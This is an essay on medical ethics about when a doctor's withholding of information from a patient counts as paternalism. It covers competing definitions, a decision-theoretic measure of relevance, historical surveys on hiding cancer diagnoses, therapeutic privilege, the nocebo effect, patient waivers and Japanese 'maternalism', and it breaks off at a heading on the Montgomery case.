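# Withholding information from patients: relevance, paternalism and the reasons behind AI advice

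## What makes withholding a fact paternalistic

Paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's own judgement, without her agreement, for her own good. Governments practise it when they make motorcyclists wear helmets. Doctors often practise it by keeping information about a patient from her because the news would hurt. Some writers on medicine openly defended this habit. L. J. Henderson, quoted in a bioethics encyclopedia's entry on *Paternalism*, warned that a doctor can do harm by "the process that is quaintly called telling the truth".

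Medical ethicists have since turned against his view, mostly on grounds of autonomy. The British Medical Association's *Autonomy or self determination* describes autonomy as the right of adults with capacity to make informed decisions about their own care. But no doctor tells a patient everything, and hardly anyone thinks doctors should.

Suppose a doctor sees a tumour on a woman's MRI scan and doesn't tell her, because he thinks the news would crush her. He also doesn't explain that the scanner uses a magnet and radio pulses to make hydrogen nuclei in her body give off signals, which a computer turns into a picture. In both cases he could tell her something she doesn't know, but almost everyone would call only the first omission paternalistic.

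The usual explanation is that the tumour is relevant to choices that are hers to make, above all about treatment, and the physics isn't. Testing that explanation requires definitions of paternalism and relevance, and philosophers disagree about how to define paternalism more than one might expect.

### Four definitions

The modern discussion of paternalism began with laws. Gerald Dworkin's 1972 paper *Paternalism* started from a list of rules that restrict what people may do, including bans on duelling, caps on interest rates, and the refusal of courts to enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into permanent servitude. On this early view, paternalism was a kind of coercion. The case of the hidden tumour fits this view badly because nobody coerces the woman. She may leave, ask for a second opinion or demand another scan, but she doesn't know she has a reason to.

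Bernard Gert, a philosopher, and Charles Culver, a psychiatrist, pressed this objection in *Paternalistic Behavior* (1976). In one of their cases a dying woman asks her doctor about her son. The doctor answers that he is doing well, though he knows that the son has just died trying to escape from prison. The doctor restricts nothing that she could do, and he still acts paternalistically. Gert and Culver therefore put the breaking of a moral rule where Dworkin had put coercion. On their definition a doctor acts paternalistically towards a patient when his behaviour shows that he believes five things:

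- that he is acting for her good;
- that he is qualified to act on her behalf;
- that what he does breaks a moral rule with regard to her, such as the rules against deceiving people or depriving them of opportunities;
- that he is justified in doing it whether or not she has consented, consents now or is about to;
- that she believes, perhaps wrongly, that she generally knows what is good for her.

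The last condition excludes infants and the permanently unconscious from the definition. The doctor who hides the tumour meets all five conditions if his silence deceives the patient. It probably does, since a patient who comes for a scan result will take silence to mean that the scan was clear. If he doesn't mention the physics of the scanner, he doesn't deceive her, so he breaks no rule, and he isn't acting for her good either. Whether withholding a fact is paternalistic therefore depends largely on what the patient expects to be told. The bioethics entry *Paternalism* similarly holds that withholding a bad diagnosis for the patient's sake is paternalistic if she asks for the information or expects a truthful answer.

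Allen Buchanan's *Medical Paternalism* (1978) includes information in its definition of paternalism. Someone acts paternalistically when he interferes with a person's freedom of action or freedom of information, or deliberately misinforms her, and would justify doing so by her own good. The definition does not require breaking a moral rule, and it has no separate clause about consent, so the word "interferes" must also cover the lack of consent. Buchanan designed it for cases like the hidden tumour. The scanner physics falls outside it, because the doctor does not leave it out for the patient's sake and she is free to ask.

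But she is also free to ask about the tumour. If the doctor keeps quiet about it but tells no lie, he interferes with her freedom of information only if failing to volunteer a fact counts as interference. If every such failure counts, every doctor constantly interferes with every patient. Buchanan therefore needs some way to pick out the facts whose omission matters.

Dworkin's later definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, says that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z when three conditions hold: (1) Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, (2) X acts without Y's consent, and (3) X acts only because X believes Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good. He lists withholding information that the person "has a right to have" among the clear cases of interference. Hiding the tumour meets all three conditions.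 Leaving out the physics fails the first, because the patient has no right to a physics lesson, and it also fails the third. The second condition allows for a waiver, so a doctor who keeps quiet because his patient asked him to tell her daughter instead is not treating her paternalistically.

Because the definition appeals to rights, we cannot apply it without first settling what a patient has a right to hear, and Dworkin accepts that in such cases the concept is no longer purely descriptive. The appeal to rights also affects the usual explanation. If we say that a patient has a right to the diagnosis because it is relevant to her choices, then relevance is already part of the definition of paternalism and cannot be an independent finding about which omissions are paternalistic.

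Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, dropped the requirement that the paternalist aim at the other person's good. *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (Cornell 2015) quotes her conditions from a 2000 paper. A acts paternalistically towards B when A's act or omission (a) aims at an effect on B or on B's sphere of legitimate agency, (b) substitutes A's judgement or agency for B's, (c) concerns B's own interests or matters that legitimately lie within B's control, and (d) rests on A's belief that his judgement or agency is, or is likely to be, in some respect better than B's on those matters. In her example, someone in a seminar takes over another person's question because he wants to hear it put properly. Shiffrin thinks he may be treating the questioner paternalistically even though he isn't trying to benefit her. Cholbi (2016) defended a similar view, on which the paternalist puts his own judgement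 in place of another person's rational will.

The doctor who hides the tumour meets Shiffrin's conditions for paternalism, because he has decided that he is a better judge than the patient of what she should face, in a matter that belongs to her. When he leaves out the physics, he does not substitute his judgement for hers.

All four definitions agree about both omissions, but the omissions differ in several ways, any of which could explain the verdict. Only one withholds a relevant fact. That omission also has a kind motive and a listener who expects to be told and, if Dworkin is right, has a right to be told. Two further invented cases separate these factors.

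In the first case, the doctor deliberately leaves out the physics because he has noticed that the phrase "hydrogen nuclei" makes patients think of radiation, and he doesn't want to frighten this one. He now has the same motive as the doctor who hides the tumour, but most people would still call the fact irrelevant. In the second case, a surgeon hides a small risk from a woman who is about to give her brother a kidney. He does this for the brother's sake, but he also believes that she would give the risk too much weight and that he is better at judging such things than she is.

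| Definition | Tumour hidden to spare her | Physics never comes up | Physics left out so as not to frighten her | Donor's risk hidden for her brother's sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gert and Culver | Paternalistic | Not | Not, unless the silence deceives her | Not |
| Buchanan | Paternalistic | Not | Paternalistic, if silence is interference | Not |
| Dworkin (later) | Paternalistic | Not | Not, unless she has a right to the fact | Not |
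| Shiffrin | Paternalistic | Not | Paternalistic | Paternalistic |

The definitions disagree about cases where a doctor withholds a trivial fact from a kind motive. For Shiffrin this can be paternalistic, because what counts is the doctor's attitude to the patient's judgement. For Dworkin, and for Gert and Culver, the motive matters only if a further condition is met, concerning either the fact itself or what the patient expects to hear. The usual explanation fits their definitions much better than Shiffrin's.

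The donor case gives some reason to disagree with her. The surgeon wrongs the donor, but "paternalism" seems an odd name for sacrificing one person's interests to another's. The definition at the start of this section includes a clause about the person's own good, so it supports the other three on that point.

### When a fact is relevant

A relevant fact, in the sense that the usual explanation needs, is one that could change what this patient would choose, given her values, in a decision that is hers to make. Decision theory has a measure for this, the value of information:

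value of a fact = E[max over options of expected utility given the fact] − max over options of expected utility without it

Utility measures how good an outcome is by the patient's own standards. E is the average over the answers she might hear, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In the first term she picks the best option after learning the answer, and in the second she has to pick now. The difference is zero if the option she would pick now remains a best choice whatever the answer, and positive if some possible answer would make switching better.

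In an invented example, a singer is considering an operation on her throat. On a scale from 0 to 100, she rates life without the operation at 80, a successful operation at 90, and an operation that damages her voice at 10. Her surgeon damages the voice in either 2% or 20% of such operations. He knows which figure is correct, but she thinks the two are equally likely.

If she has to choose without the figure, she faces an average risk of 11%. The operation is then worth 0.89 × 90 + 0.11 × 10 = 81.2 to her. That beats 80, just, and she goes ahead. Now suppose that he tells her first. If the rate is 2%, the operation is worth 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 10 = 88.4, and she has it. If the rate is 20%, it is worth 0.80 × 90 + 0.20 × 10 = 74, so she declines and keeps her 80. Before she hears the answer, her prospects are worth the average of 88.4 and 80, which is 84.2. The surgeon's figure is worth 3 points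 to her. (Her break-even risk is 12.5%. Above that she is better off without the operation.)

Another patient has the same condition and the same surgeon, but she doesn't sing, and she rates voice damage at 85. For her, the operation has an expected value of 89.9 if the surgeon's rate of voice damage is 2% and 89 if it is 20%. She would have the operation even if damage were certain, since 85 is still better than the 80 she gives to going without it. Learning the rate has no value to her because it can't change her decision, so the fact is irrelevant to her even though it is relevant to the first patient.

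A surgeon who decides on his own that the figure isn't worth mentioning is therefore guessing whether the patient is a 10 or an 85, which he can't learn from the scan. The courts' test of material risk involves the same choice between a typical person and the actual patient, since a risk is material if a reasonable patient or this patient would attach significance to it.

The patient may not know her own utilities either. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) includes an informative model and an interpretive one. In the informative model, the doctor supplies all the relevant facts and the patient's values settle the choice, on the assumption that she knows what those values are. In the interpretive model, her values are often half-formed and in conflict, and the doctor helps her work them out. A woman who has never thought about what losing her voice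 would mean can't yet say whether the surgeon's record matters to her. Hearing about the risk may prompt her to think about it, and a formula that takes her utilities as given leaves out this effect.

The measure also applies to a question rather than to its answer. Suppose that the singer's surgeon has the 2% rate and keeps it to himself. She was going to have the operation anyway, so his silence changes nothing, though the question he left unanswered was worth 3 points to her. Surgeons with good records should still disclose them. If only they stayed silent, patients could infer the good record from the silence, and if the other surgeons stayed silent too, patients like the singer would have the operation at 20%.

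People can also misunderstand what they hear. The woman in the scanner might refuse the scan on hearing about nuclei because she takes the word to mean radioactivity. Under the formula, the fact has no value to her, since anyone who understood it would have the scan regardless. Yet hearing it would change her decision. Wording alone can have this effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. So a fact can change a person's choice without helping her choose well by her own values. The doctor who avoids the word "nuclei" therefore has some excuse, but a weak one, because he could add that the machine uses no radioactive material and let her decide.

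More seriously, people want facts for purposes other than choosing between treatments. A patient with an incurable disease may have no medical decision left that the diagnosis could alter, but she may still want to write a will, patch up a quarrel or see the sea. The measure could be widened to count every decision in her life, but then the doctor could almost never work out which facts score zero. Genetic counsellors face this problem when a test shows that a woman's husband is not the father of her child. The result may be irrelevant to the medical question that brought the couple in and still matter greatly to the rest of their lives. According to the bioethics entry *Paternalism*, some counsellors withhold it because it could cause conflict in the marriage.

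A patient may also want facts that don't help her make any decision. She may want to understand what is happening to her, or to know the reasons for a recommendation, both those that make it right for her and those that actually led to it. After an operation has gone wrong, she may want to know what happened so that she can hold someone to account, even though it is too late to change the choice about the operation.

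In an example from Dworkin, a man drowns horribly after his car goes off a bridge, and a doctor tells his widow that he died instantly. None of her future decisions need depend on how he died. The same is true of the dying mother in Gert and Culver's case. Dworkin notes that such lies are often meant to affect a person's mood rather than any particular choice. They certainly seem paternalistic, and if they are, a fact doesn't have to be relevant to a choice for withholding it to be paternalistic.

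This does some damage to the usual explanation, but both doctors lie, and a lie can be wrong whatever it is about. Most people would hope that a doctor wouldn't volunteer the details of the drowning to a widow who hasn't asked. The link between relevance and paternalism therefore holds up better for silence than for lying.

### Relevance and motive together

Relevance concerns the fact and the patient. Motive concerns the doctor. Crossing the two gives four kinds of omission.

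| | For the patient's good | For time, cost or embarrassment |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant fact | Paternalistic withholding: the tumour hidden to spare her | Self-serving withholding: the surgeon hides his 20% rate because he is ashamed of it |
| Irrelevant fact | Protective omission: the physics left out so as not to worry or tire her | Routine omission: the physics left out because the clinic is busy |

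Paternalistic withholding can be as ordinary as choosing which facts to mention. Emanuel and Emanuel describe a paternalistic doctor who gives the patient "selected information" that will encourage her to accept the treatment he prefers. Their imagined patient is 43 and has breast cancer that has not reached the lymph nodes. The paternalistic doctor tells her that recent studies of chemotherapy suggest better survival without recurrence, and that a few months of hardship are worth it. The informative doctor adds that individual studies suggest no gain in overall survival, that a review of all the studies suggests there is one, and that she could join a trial. Everything the paternalistic doctor says may be true, but he leaves out information that might have made her hesitate.

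Self-serving withholding is wrong for a simpler reason. The singer's surgeon is embarrassed about his 20% rate, so he lets her sign without telling her. She goes into an operation worth 74 to her when she could have had 80. The decision was hers, and he got her agreement by withholding the one number that would have changed it. But he isn't being paternalistic, because he didn't consider her good at all and so wasn't putting it ahead of her judgement. He isn't paternalistic by Shiffrin's standard either, because he hasn't concluded that he judges better than she does. If anything, he fears that she would judge correctly.

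Cornell would object to sorting omissions by motive. He grants that the approach has a natural appeal, since a host who serves no dessert seems paternalistic if his reason is that his guests are getting fat, but not if it is that he is short of money. But Cornell argues that what a person intends generally makes no difference to whether he may do the thing. In a case he borrows from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, Alfred gives his dying wife what he believes is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Giving it to her is permissible despite his vile intention. Cornell also thinks that people can be paternalistic by accident. On his own account, the trouble with paternalism is that it expresses the view that the other person can't make good judgements for herself. A singer who later discovers her surgeon's silence might well take it that way, whatever he intended.

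This has some merit, since the singer loses the same choice either way and may not care why. Motives are also mixed. A doctor who hides a tumour to spare the patient also spares himself a dreadful conversation. If Dworkin's "only because" is read strictly, acting partly out of cowardice could mean that the doctor isn't being paternalistic. Dworkin himself asks whether the condition is too strong.

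Motive still affects how a doctor can defend withholding a fact. A doctor who did it for the patient's good can argue that the harm he prevented was grave enough to justify it. Therapeutic privilege, the permission to withhold a fact when telling it would seriously harm the patient, rests on an argument of that form. The embarrassed surgeon can't argue this way. Cornell stresses the insult, but *Paternalistic persuasion*, a 2023 paper on doctors who press their patients, rejects the related view that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist thinks himself superior. It holds that when a doctor operates on a man against his will, the insult is arguably not the worst thing about it. The loss of control over one's own body is a better candidate, and the singer's complaint seems to be of that sort.

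### Informed consent and its limits

Both kinds of withholding in the top row of the table damage informed consent, the requirement that a patient know what she is agreeing to when she agrees to treatment. *Two cheers for medical paternalism*, an essay on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, says informed consent requires that a competent patient receive full disclosure about the treatment, understand it, and consent voluntarily. American law changed its standard for disclosure in the early 1970s. According to Emanuel and Emanuel, the standard had been "physician based", and after the Canterbury case of 1972 the emphasis moved to the facts a patient needs to apply her own values.

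Full disclosure can't mean telling patients everything, however, and the British philosopher Onora O'Neill gave a reason that applies even when doctors have time. In *Paternalism and Partial Autonomy* (1984), she attacked the contrast between healthy adults, who supposedly decide for themselves, and patients, who supposedly need looking after. She argued that everyone's autonomy is partial and that illness limits it further. People consent to a proposal under some description of it, without foreseeing all the consequences. Someone who agrees to "an operation on the throat" hasn't thereby agreed to every risk involved, and a healthy person signing a mortgage is in much the same position.

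O'Neill concluded that nobody can consent to every aspect of a treatment, and that respect for patients requires only that they be able to understand and refuse the fundamental aspects, such as what is wrong with them and what the doctor proposes to do about it. Minor or ancillary aspects don't need specific consent. We can therefore tell without any calculation that the tumour is fundamental and the scanner physics isn't. The distinction also explains why the widow's case feels different from a patient's, since nobody is proposing to do anything to her.

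It settles the singer's case less neatly. A risk to the voice is ancillary for some patients and fundamental for her, so the doctor still has to find out which kind of patient he is treating. O'Neill offered no formula for that and thought standard consent forms a poor substitute, because whether a patient has a real chance to refuse depends on what she can take in that day. A frightened woman who hears forty risks in five minutes may be less able to say no than one who hears the three that matter to her.

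## The hidden cancer diagnosis

In the middle of the twentieth century, most American doctors hid cancer diagnoses from their patients. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published *What to Tell Cancer Patients*, a survey of 219 doctors at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago. He asked them for their usual policy and their reasons for it, and 90% said they generally didn't tell cancer patients their diagnosis. According to CancerNetwork, even the doctors who did tell patients often avoided the words "cancer" and "malignancy".

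By 1977 doctors' answers had reversed. For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 members of a university hospital's medical staff. Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell patients they had cancer.

### What the surveys can show

Only 38% of the university doctors replied, and those who favoured telling patients may have been keener to answer. But non-response alone can't explain the gap between them and the Chicago doctors. Even if all 435 who didn't reply preferred not to tell, about 37% of the staff would still have favoured telling, compared with 10% of the doctors who answered in Chicago.

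The choice of hospital could account for some of it. Later writers have tended to forget how local Oken's sample was: *Talking to patients about cancer*, a 1996 editorial in the *BMJ*, turns his respondents into "surgeons in the United States". Other surveys of the time do point the same way, though. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* cites one from 1953 in which 31% of 442 Philadelphia doctors always told patients the details of the diagnosis, and another from 1960, of 5,000 doctors, in which 16% always told. ("Always" is a stricter standard than Oken's "generally", so the figures don't line up exactly.)

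The larger problem is that doctors were describing their own policy, which can differ greatly from what patients hear. Tsoussis, Papadogiorgaki and colleagues, in *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis*, questioned Greek doctors and nurses who weren't cancer specialists. Of these, 89% called information a patient's right, yet they accurately informed only about one in ten of their new cancer patients. *In the Literature* (1999) describes a 1991 study of 1,171 Italian breast cancer patients, of whom 47% said they had been told they had cancer. Only 25% of their doctors admitted that they hadn't given accurate information. One percentage counts patients and the other counts doctors, but the gap suggests that many of these doctors thought they had informed patients who still didn't know they had cancer.

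Doctors who disclose a cancer diagnosis may still withhold the prognosis. UChicago Medicine's *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients* (2001) describes a study of dying cancer patients in which doctors were willing to give their best estimate of survival in only 37% of cases.

The two American surveys show that the accepted view among hospital doctors reversed within sixteen years, but they don't measure how many patients in 1977 actually heard the word "cancer" or whether hearing it helped them.

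In both surveys, doctors attributed their policy mainly to clinical experience, even though, as Novack and colleagues point out, the two policies were opposite. Answers to Oken's other questions suggested that his respondents had made up their minds before gaining that experience, for emotional and personal reasons. Experience could then fail to correct them, because a doctor who never tells patients they have cancer never sees one take the news well. CancerNetwork repeats one doctor's story of a man who seemed healthy until he learned of his cancer, then lost interest in life and declined steadily until he died. But the cancer itself might have caused an equally fast decline if he had never been told.

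### Buchanan's three arguments

Buchanan's definition of paternalism includes interference with a person's freedom of information. He took the doctors' case for withholding the diagnosis more seriously than they had, and set it out as three arguments.

The first argument for withholding the diagnosis is that doctors have a duty to prevent harm, and telling this patient she has cancer would harm her greatly, so her doctor may keep it from her. Buchanan objected that the conclusion doesn't follow, because silence can harm her too. The doctor has to show that telling her would do more harm on balance than not telling her.

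That is much harder to know, because the doctor would have to compare two versions of the rest of her life. If she knows, he must predict how distressed she will be, whether the distress will lift, and what she will do with the months she has. If she doesn't, he must predict whether she will guess from her weight loss, how her husband's lies at every visit will affect her, and how she will react if a nurse lets the truth slip. Then he has to put a value on each version, deciding, for example, whether a winter of grief in which she finishes her book is better or worse than a cheerful winter in which she doesn't get round to it.

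Doctors have often cited the risk of suicide as a reason to hide a cancer diagnosis. Buchanan thought that even a reliable prediction of suicide wouldn't be enough to justify this, since the doctor would also have to judge that the patient would be wrong to prefer death to what lay ahead of her. Medical training doesn't equip doctors to make that judgement. They would need to know the patient intimately, and hospital specialists rarely do.

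The doctor doesn't know that telling will do more good than harm either, but a patient who hears the news and wishes she hadn't can at least refuse to hear more, ask for help or decide how to live with it. If the doctor wrongly keeps quiet, she can't do anything about it, because she doesn't know there is anything to do. Buchanan's reply works best against a general policy of silence, which is what Oken's respondents had. It is weaker against the rare doctor with specific evidence that telling would do harm, such as a patient's suicide attempt after her last diagnosis.

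The second argument is that a patient who puts herself in a doctor's care implicitly authorises him to do whatever is best for her, including withholding information. Buchanan doubted that many patients understand the relationship this way, and added that a patient who did would only have authorised the doctor to prevent harm. The doctor would still need to know that telling her would do more harm than good, which the supposed contract does not establish.

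Otis Bowen, a general practitioner in a small Indiana town, asked 477 of his patients whether they would want to know if they had cancer, and Time magazine reported that 96½% would. Support was lower in surveys for the American Cancer Society, which asked the public whether a doctor who finds cancer should tell the person. In 1948, 63% gave a clear yes, followed by 64% in 1955 and 60% in 1962. The wording may explain the difference, since Bowen asked people about themselves and the society asked about "a person". People may be more willing to keep a diagnosis from someone else than to have their own kept from them.

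The best evidence for the second argument comes from Tokyo. In *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues (2004) posted a questionnaire to 443 registered voters and got 246 back. About 168 respondents wanted full disclosure of a diagnosis without delay, but 70% of those said they would go along with the doctor's discretion. So a person can want the truth and also trust a doctor to decide when she should have it. But Miyata and colleagues learned this by asking. A doctor can ask too, so it seems odd for him to rely instead on an agreement he has only imagined.

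The third argument is that the patient couldn't understand. Lipkin, a doctor, claimed in *On Telling Patients the Truth* (*Newsweek*, 1979) that it is often impossible to give patients accurate information, because they have mistaken ideas of how the body works and hear selectively when they are anxious. Buchanan answered that a patient doesn't need a doctor's understanding of her disease, only a grasp of her options and what each is likely to mean for her. Nearly every adult can understand "You have a cancer, and if we leave it, it will probably spread." Far fewer could follow the physics of the scanner, which is one more reason why nobody minds when the doctor leaves it out.

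Lipkin was surely right that frightened people take in little, but a doctor can deal with that by having a second conversation. The first and third arguments also fit together badly, because it is hard to see how news the patient can't understand could crush her. A misunderstanding might crush her, but then the doctor ought to correct it. Doctors still use the two arguments together. *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* quotes a list of modern justifications for withholding information that begins with patients worrying and goes on to patients not understanding.

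### Therapeutic privilege

The law kept a small part of the first argument as therapeutic privilege. In the Canterbury case, the American court that widened doctors' duty to disclose also allowed a doctor to stay silent when disclosure would threaten the patient's health. The judges had in mind patients who would become so ill or distraught that they couldn't decide rationally, or who would suffer psychological damage. *Health Care Ethics I*, a US Army course, adds that the doctor must still get consent from someone, usually a relative, so the patient may be the only person in the family who doesn't know.

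The same court ruled that the exception for harm does not let a doctor withhold information merely because the patient might then refuse a treatment he thinks she needs. Many facts are relevant because they could lead the patient to refuse. If doctors could withhold facts for that reason, they would escape much of their duty to disclose, and the most relevant facts would be the easiest to justify hiding. The singer's surgeon, for example, could hide his 20% rate because she would refuse the operation if she knew it.

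Professional bodies now rarely allow doctors to use the privilege. In *Decision making and consent* (2020), the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, allows them to withhold information only in very exceptional circumstances, when they believe it would cause serious harm. The chance that the patient will be upset, refuse treatment or choose a different one doesn't count as serious harm. The council also tells doctors to take legal advice if they are considering withholding information. The American Medical Association goes further. Its code of ethics treats withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent as unacceptable, except in an emergency when she can't make decisions. A doctor may still break the news over several conversations and ask the patient each time how much she wants to hear.

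In *The Grand Inquisitor's Choice*, a comment on a report by the association's ethics council, Pirakitikulr and Bursztajn (2006) argue that "privilege" is usually the wrong word, because withholding information burdens the alliance between doctor and patient. They think a doctor could use the privilege properly only after listening carefully to the patient. That comes close to Buchanan's demand that the doctor know the patient's whole life. Few doctors who have listened that carefully will still need to guess what the patient wants.

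### Side effects that come from being told

Any harm from a patient's refusal comes through her own choice, but some information can harm patients without any choice on their part. Patients who hear that a drug can cause headaches are more likely to report them, even if the tablet contains only sugar. Researchers call this the nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect.

In *Finasteride 5 mg and sexual side effects* (2007), Nicola Mondaini and colleagues tested whether warning patients about side effects makes them more likely to report them. They gave finasteride, a drug that shrinks the prostate, to 120 sexually active men with enlarged prostates, without telling them its name. They told half of the men that it could cause erectile dysfunction, loss of libido and problems with ejaculation, though uncommonly, and did not mention these effects to the other half. A year later,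 107 men were still in the trial. Of the men who had been warned, 43.6% reported at least one sexual side effect, compared with 15.3% of the others. For erectile dysfunction alone, the figures were 30.9% and 9.6%.

All of the men took the same drug, so the warning probably caused the difference in reported side effects, but it is less clear how. Some warned men may have developed problems through worry. Others may have noticed and reported something they would otherwise have put down to age. The numbers are small, with about 24 warned men and 8 unwarned men reporting side effects, but the effect is too large to ignore.

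This case also violates an assumption behind the measure of relevance used so far. Information can't have negative value if hearing it only helps the patient choose between outcomes without changing them. Here, hearing the fact makes one of the outcomes worse, so its value could be negative.

In a hypothetical example, warning two men about a drug's sexual side effects raises their true risk of having them from 15% to 44%. Both men rate life without the drug at 80 and life on the drug without side effects at 90. The first man rates life on the drug with the side effects at 75. Without a warning, the drug is worth 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 75 = 87.75 to him. With a warning, it is worth 0.56 × 90 + 0.44 × 75 = 83.4. He takes it in both cases, so the warning leaves him more than 4 points worse off and gives him no benefit. The second man rates life on the drug with the side effects at 10. Without a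 warning, he takes a drug that is worth 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 10 = 78 to him. With a warning, he refuses it and stays at 80.

The warning hurts the first man and helps the second. The doctor can't easily find out which one he is treating, because asking "How much would trouble with sex matter to you?" already gives the warning.

In *To tell the truth, the whole truth, may do patients harm* (2012), Rebecca Wells and Ted Kaptchuk proposed "contextualized informed consent" as a solution. Doctors would decide what to mention based on the possible side effects, the patient and the diagnosis. They would still warn of dangers specific to the drug. But with an anxious patient who tends to develop every symptom on the leaflet, they might leave out vague, harmless side effects such as tiredness or mild nausea, which people often get from expectation alone.

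This seems reasonable for tiredness, but the doctor tailors the information by his own estimate of what the patient can bear and would care about, and she doesn't know he has done it. Oken's respondents followed the same policy on a larger scale. A patient who doesn't know that her tablets can cause nausea may also look for another cause, or put up with it when she could have switched. And the proposal helps least where the nocebo effect is most troubling, with sexual side effects, which are neither vague nor trivial and which determine the second man's decision.

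Doctors have other ways to reduce the harm. They can say that most men on finasteride have no sexual problems, which is true and less alarming than a bare list, though the choice of wording can steer patients too. Or they can explain the nocebo effect, in which expecting some of the drug's milder side effects makes them more likely, and ask whether the patient wants to hear about all of the side effects or only those that are dangerous or need action. A doctor who gives the shorter list because the patient chose it isn't bypassing the patient's judgement.

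### Patients who don't want to know

That answer is a waiver, and a patient can also give one about a cancer diagnosis. The philosopher Dan Brock defended waivers in an essay reprinted in *Ethics and the Health Care Professions*. He argued that nurses and doctors have no standing authority to act on people for their own good. If a stranger gave you a beneficial injection in the street, you would say she had no right to. A nurse has the right only because the patient has agreed to her care, and the patient sets the terms. One patient may insist on hearing every fact and alternative, while another may tell the staff to do whatever they think best and not bother him with the details. Brock thought either arrangement could be justified if the patient wanted it.

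The Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine, signed at Oviedo in 1997, gives the second patient legal backing. It entitles everyone to know the information collected about their health and requires doctors to respect the wishes of people who would rather not know. The World Medical Association also recognises this right not to know, except when someone else's life depends on the information.

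If a patient has waived the right to be told the diagnosis, it is still just as relevant, and the doctor may well be glad to spare the patient, but his silence isn't paternalistic. The usual explanation therefore also needs a clause about consent, like the one in Dworkin's definition.

A patient who waives her right to be told a diagnosis has to waive a kind of fact, such as any finding of cancer, because she can't knowingly waive a particular fact without learning it. If she does this before a biopsy and the doctor then tells her nothing, she can infer that it found cancer. The waiver works better if she names someone else to receive the result whatever it is, or asks to hear only about decisions she has to make herself. Even then, the treatment may reveal the diagnosis, because it is difficult to agree to chemotherapy without learning what it is for.

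### Maternalism in Japan

Telling the family instead of the patient used to be common well beyond Japan. In 1984 Holland, Geary and colleagues, in *Psychosocial issues*, surveyed members of an international society for the psychology of cancer and received replies from 90 people in 20 countries. Respondents reported that doctors often avoided the word "cancer" with the patient and usually told the relatives. The practice lasted longer in Japan than in the United States. As late as 2006, on average 59.3% of cancer patients in Japanese hospitals with fewer than 50 beds had been told their diagnosis, compared with 83.3% in hospitals with more than 500.

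Those figures come from *Medical Maternalism*, in which Specker Sullivan argues that foreign critics are wrong to call the practice paternalistic. On her definition, a paternalist disregards the patient's will or decides against it, whereas a Japanese doctor who stays silent is trying to follow it. He stays silent mainly when the patient has shown no wish to know or to take part in decisions, when he believes she really wants silence, and when he expects the news to shock her badly enough to harm her and her treatment. Specker Sullivan calls this maternalism, which means acting in a person's best interests, and probably in line with her will, without her expressed consent. Her model is a mother who picks activities for her children by watching what they are starting to enjoy, rather than a father who decides what is good for them "because he said so".

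This is a real difference in attitude. On Shiffrin's account, the doctor may not be acting paternalistically if he isn't putting his judgement in place of the patient's. But if paternalism includes bypassing a person's judgement without her agreement, maternalism is a gentler form of it, because the patient still hasn't agreed. The name matters less than whether the doctor has correctly judged what she wants. Specker Sullivan accepts this, and calls silence that goes against the patient's wishes maternalism done badly.

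Specker Sullivan requires long acquaintance and trust as evidence of the patient's will, which rules out a doctor who has just met the patient in an emergency room. The trust must also cover the decision in question, since a patient who lets her doctor choose between two prescriptions hasn't let him choose her surgery. She points out that explicit statements aren't certain evidence either. A man who signed a form asking doctors to do everything possible may regret it once he is on a ventilator.

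He did sign the form, though, and he can say so if he changes his mind. A patient who doesn't know her diagnosis can't tell the doctor that he has misjudged her. Her silence is also poor evidence that she doesn't want to know. She may not ask because she is shy, thinks the doctor looks busy, or assumes he would have told her if anything was wrong.

Doctors also seem to underestimate how many patients want to be told. *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care* compares what patients wanted with what doctors thought they wanted. One patient (0.3%) would have left a cancer diagnosis to the family, but 13.6% of the doctors thought their patients preferred this. Of the patients, 98.1% wanted to know about a terminal illness.

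When few patients would rather not know their diagnosis, even a doctor who usually judges their wishes correctly can end up withholding it mostly from people who want it. Suppose he is right nine times in ten, whether or not the patient wants to know. If 5 patients in 100 would rather not know, he correctly identifies 4.5 of them on average, but he also misjudges 9.5 of the other 95, so about two thirds of the patients he doesn't tell would have wanted the truth. If a third of all patients would rather not know, only about one in five of those he doesn't tell would have wanted it. The Tokyo survey suggests that Japan in 2004 may have been closer to the second case, since somewhat under a third of the respondents didn't ask for full disclosure without delay. Withholding a diagnosis could therefore be defensible in one country and reckless in another, even if the doctors are equally good at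 judging what patients want.

The family's word can substitute for the patient's only if the family is reporting what the patient wants. A daughter who asks a doctor not to tell her mother may know what her mother wants, or she may be dreading the conversation. *Cancer physicians’ attitude towards treatment of the elderly cancer patient*, a survey of cancer doctors in another developed Asian country, found that 54% would tell an older patient's family first and only 9% would tell the patient directly. The family's wish for silence was among the top three reasons for not telling the patient for 84% of the doctors.

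Specker Sullivan's evidence of harm is weak as well. She cites a national study in which Japanese cancer patients' risk of death by suicide or other external injury in the year after diagnosis was 20 times that of healthy people. But the cancer itself could have raised the risk, since it brings pain and fear even to patients whose doctors tell them they have an ulcer. To show that disclosure causes harm, a study would have to compare patients who knew they had cancer with patients who had it but didn't know.

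A doctor could gather better evidence by recalling how the patient took earlier bad news, whether she was later glad to have had it, or what she said when a friend's family hid a diagnosis. Best of all, he could ask her before the tests how she would like to handle the results and whether she wants someone else to hear them first. If she answers, he has a waiver or a request for the truth and needn't guess. If she brushes the question aside, a family doctor who has known her for twenty years may understand what she means, but a surgeon who has just met her should probably ask again.

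## Montgomery v Lanarkshire and the undisclosed risk of a vaginal birth

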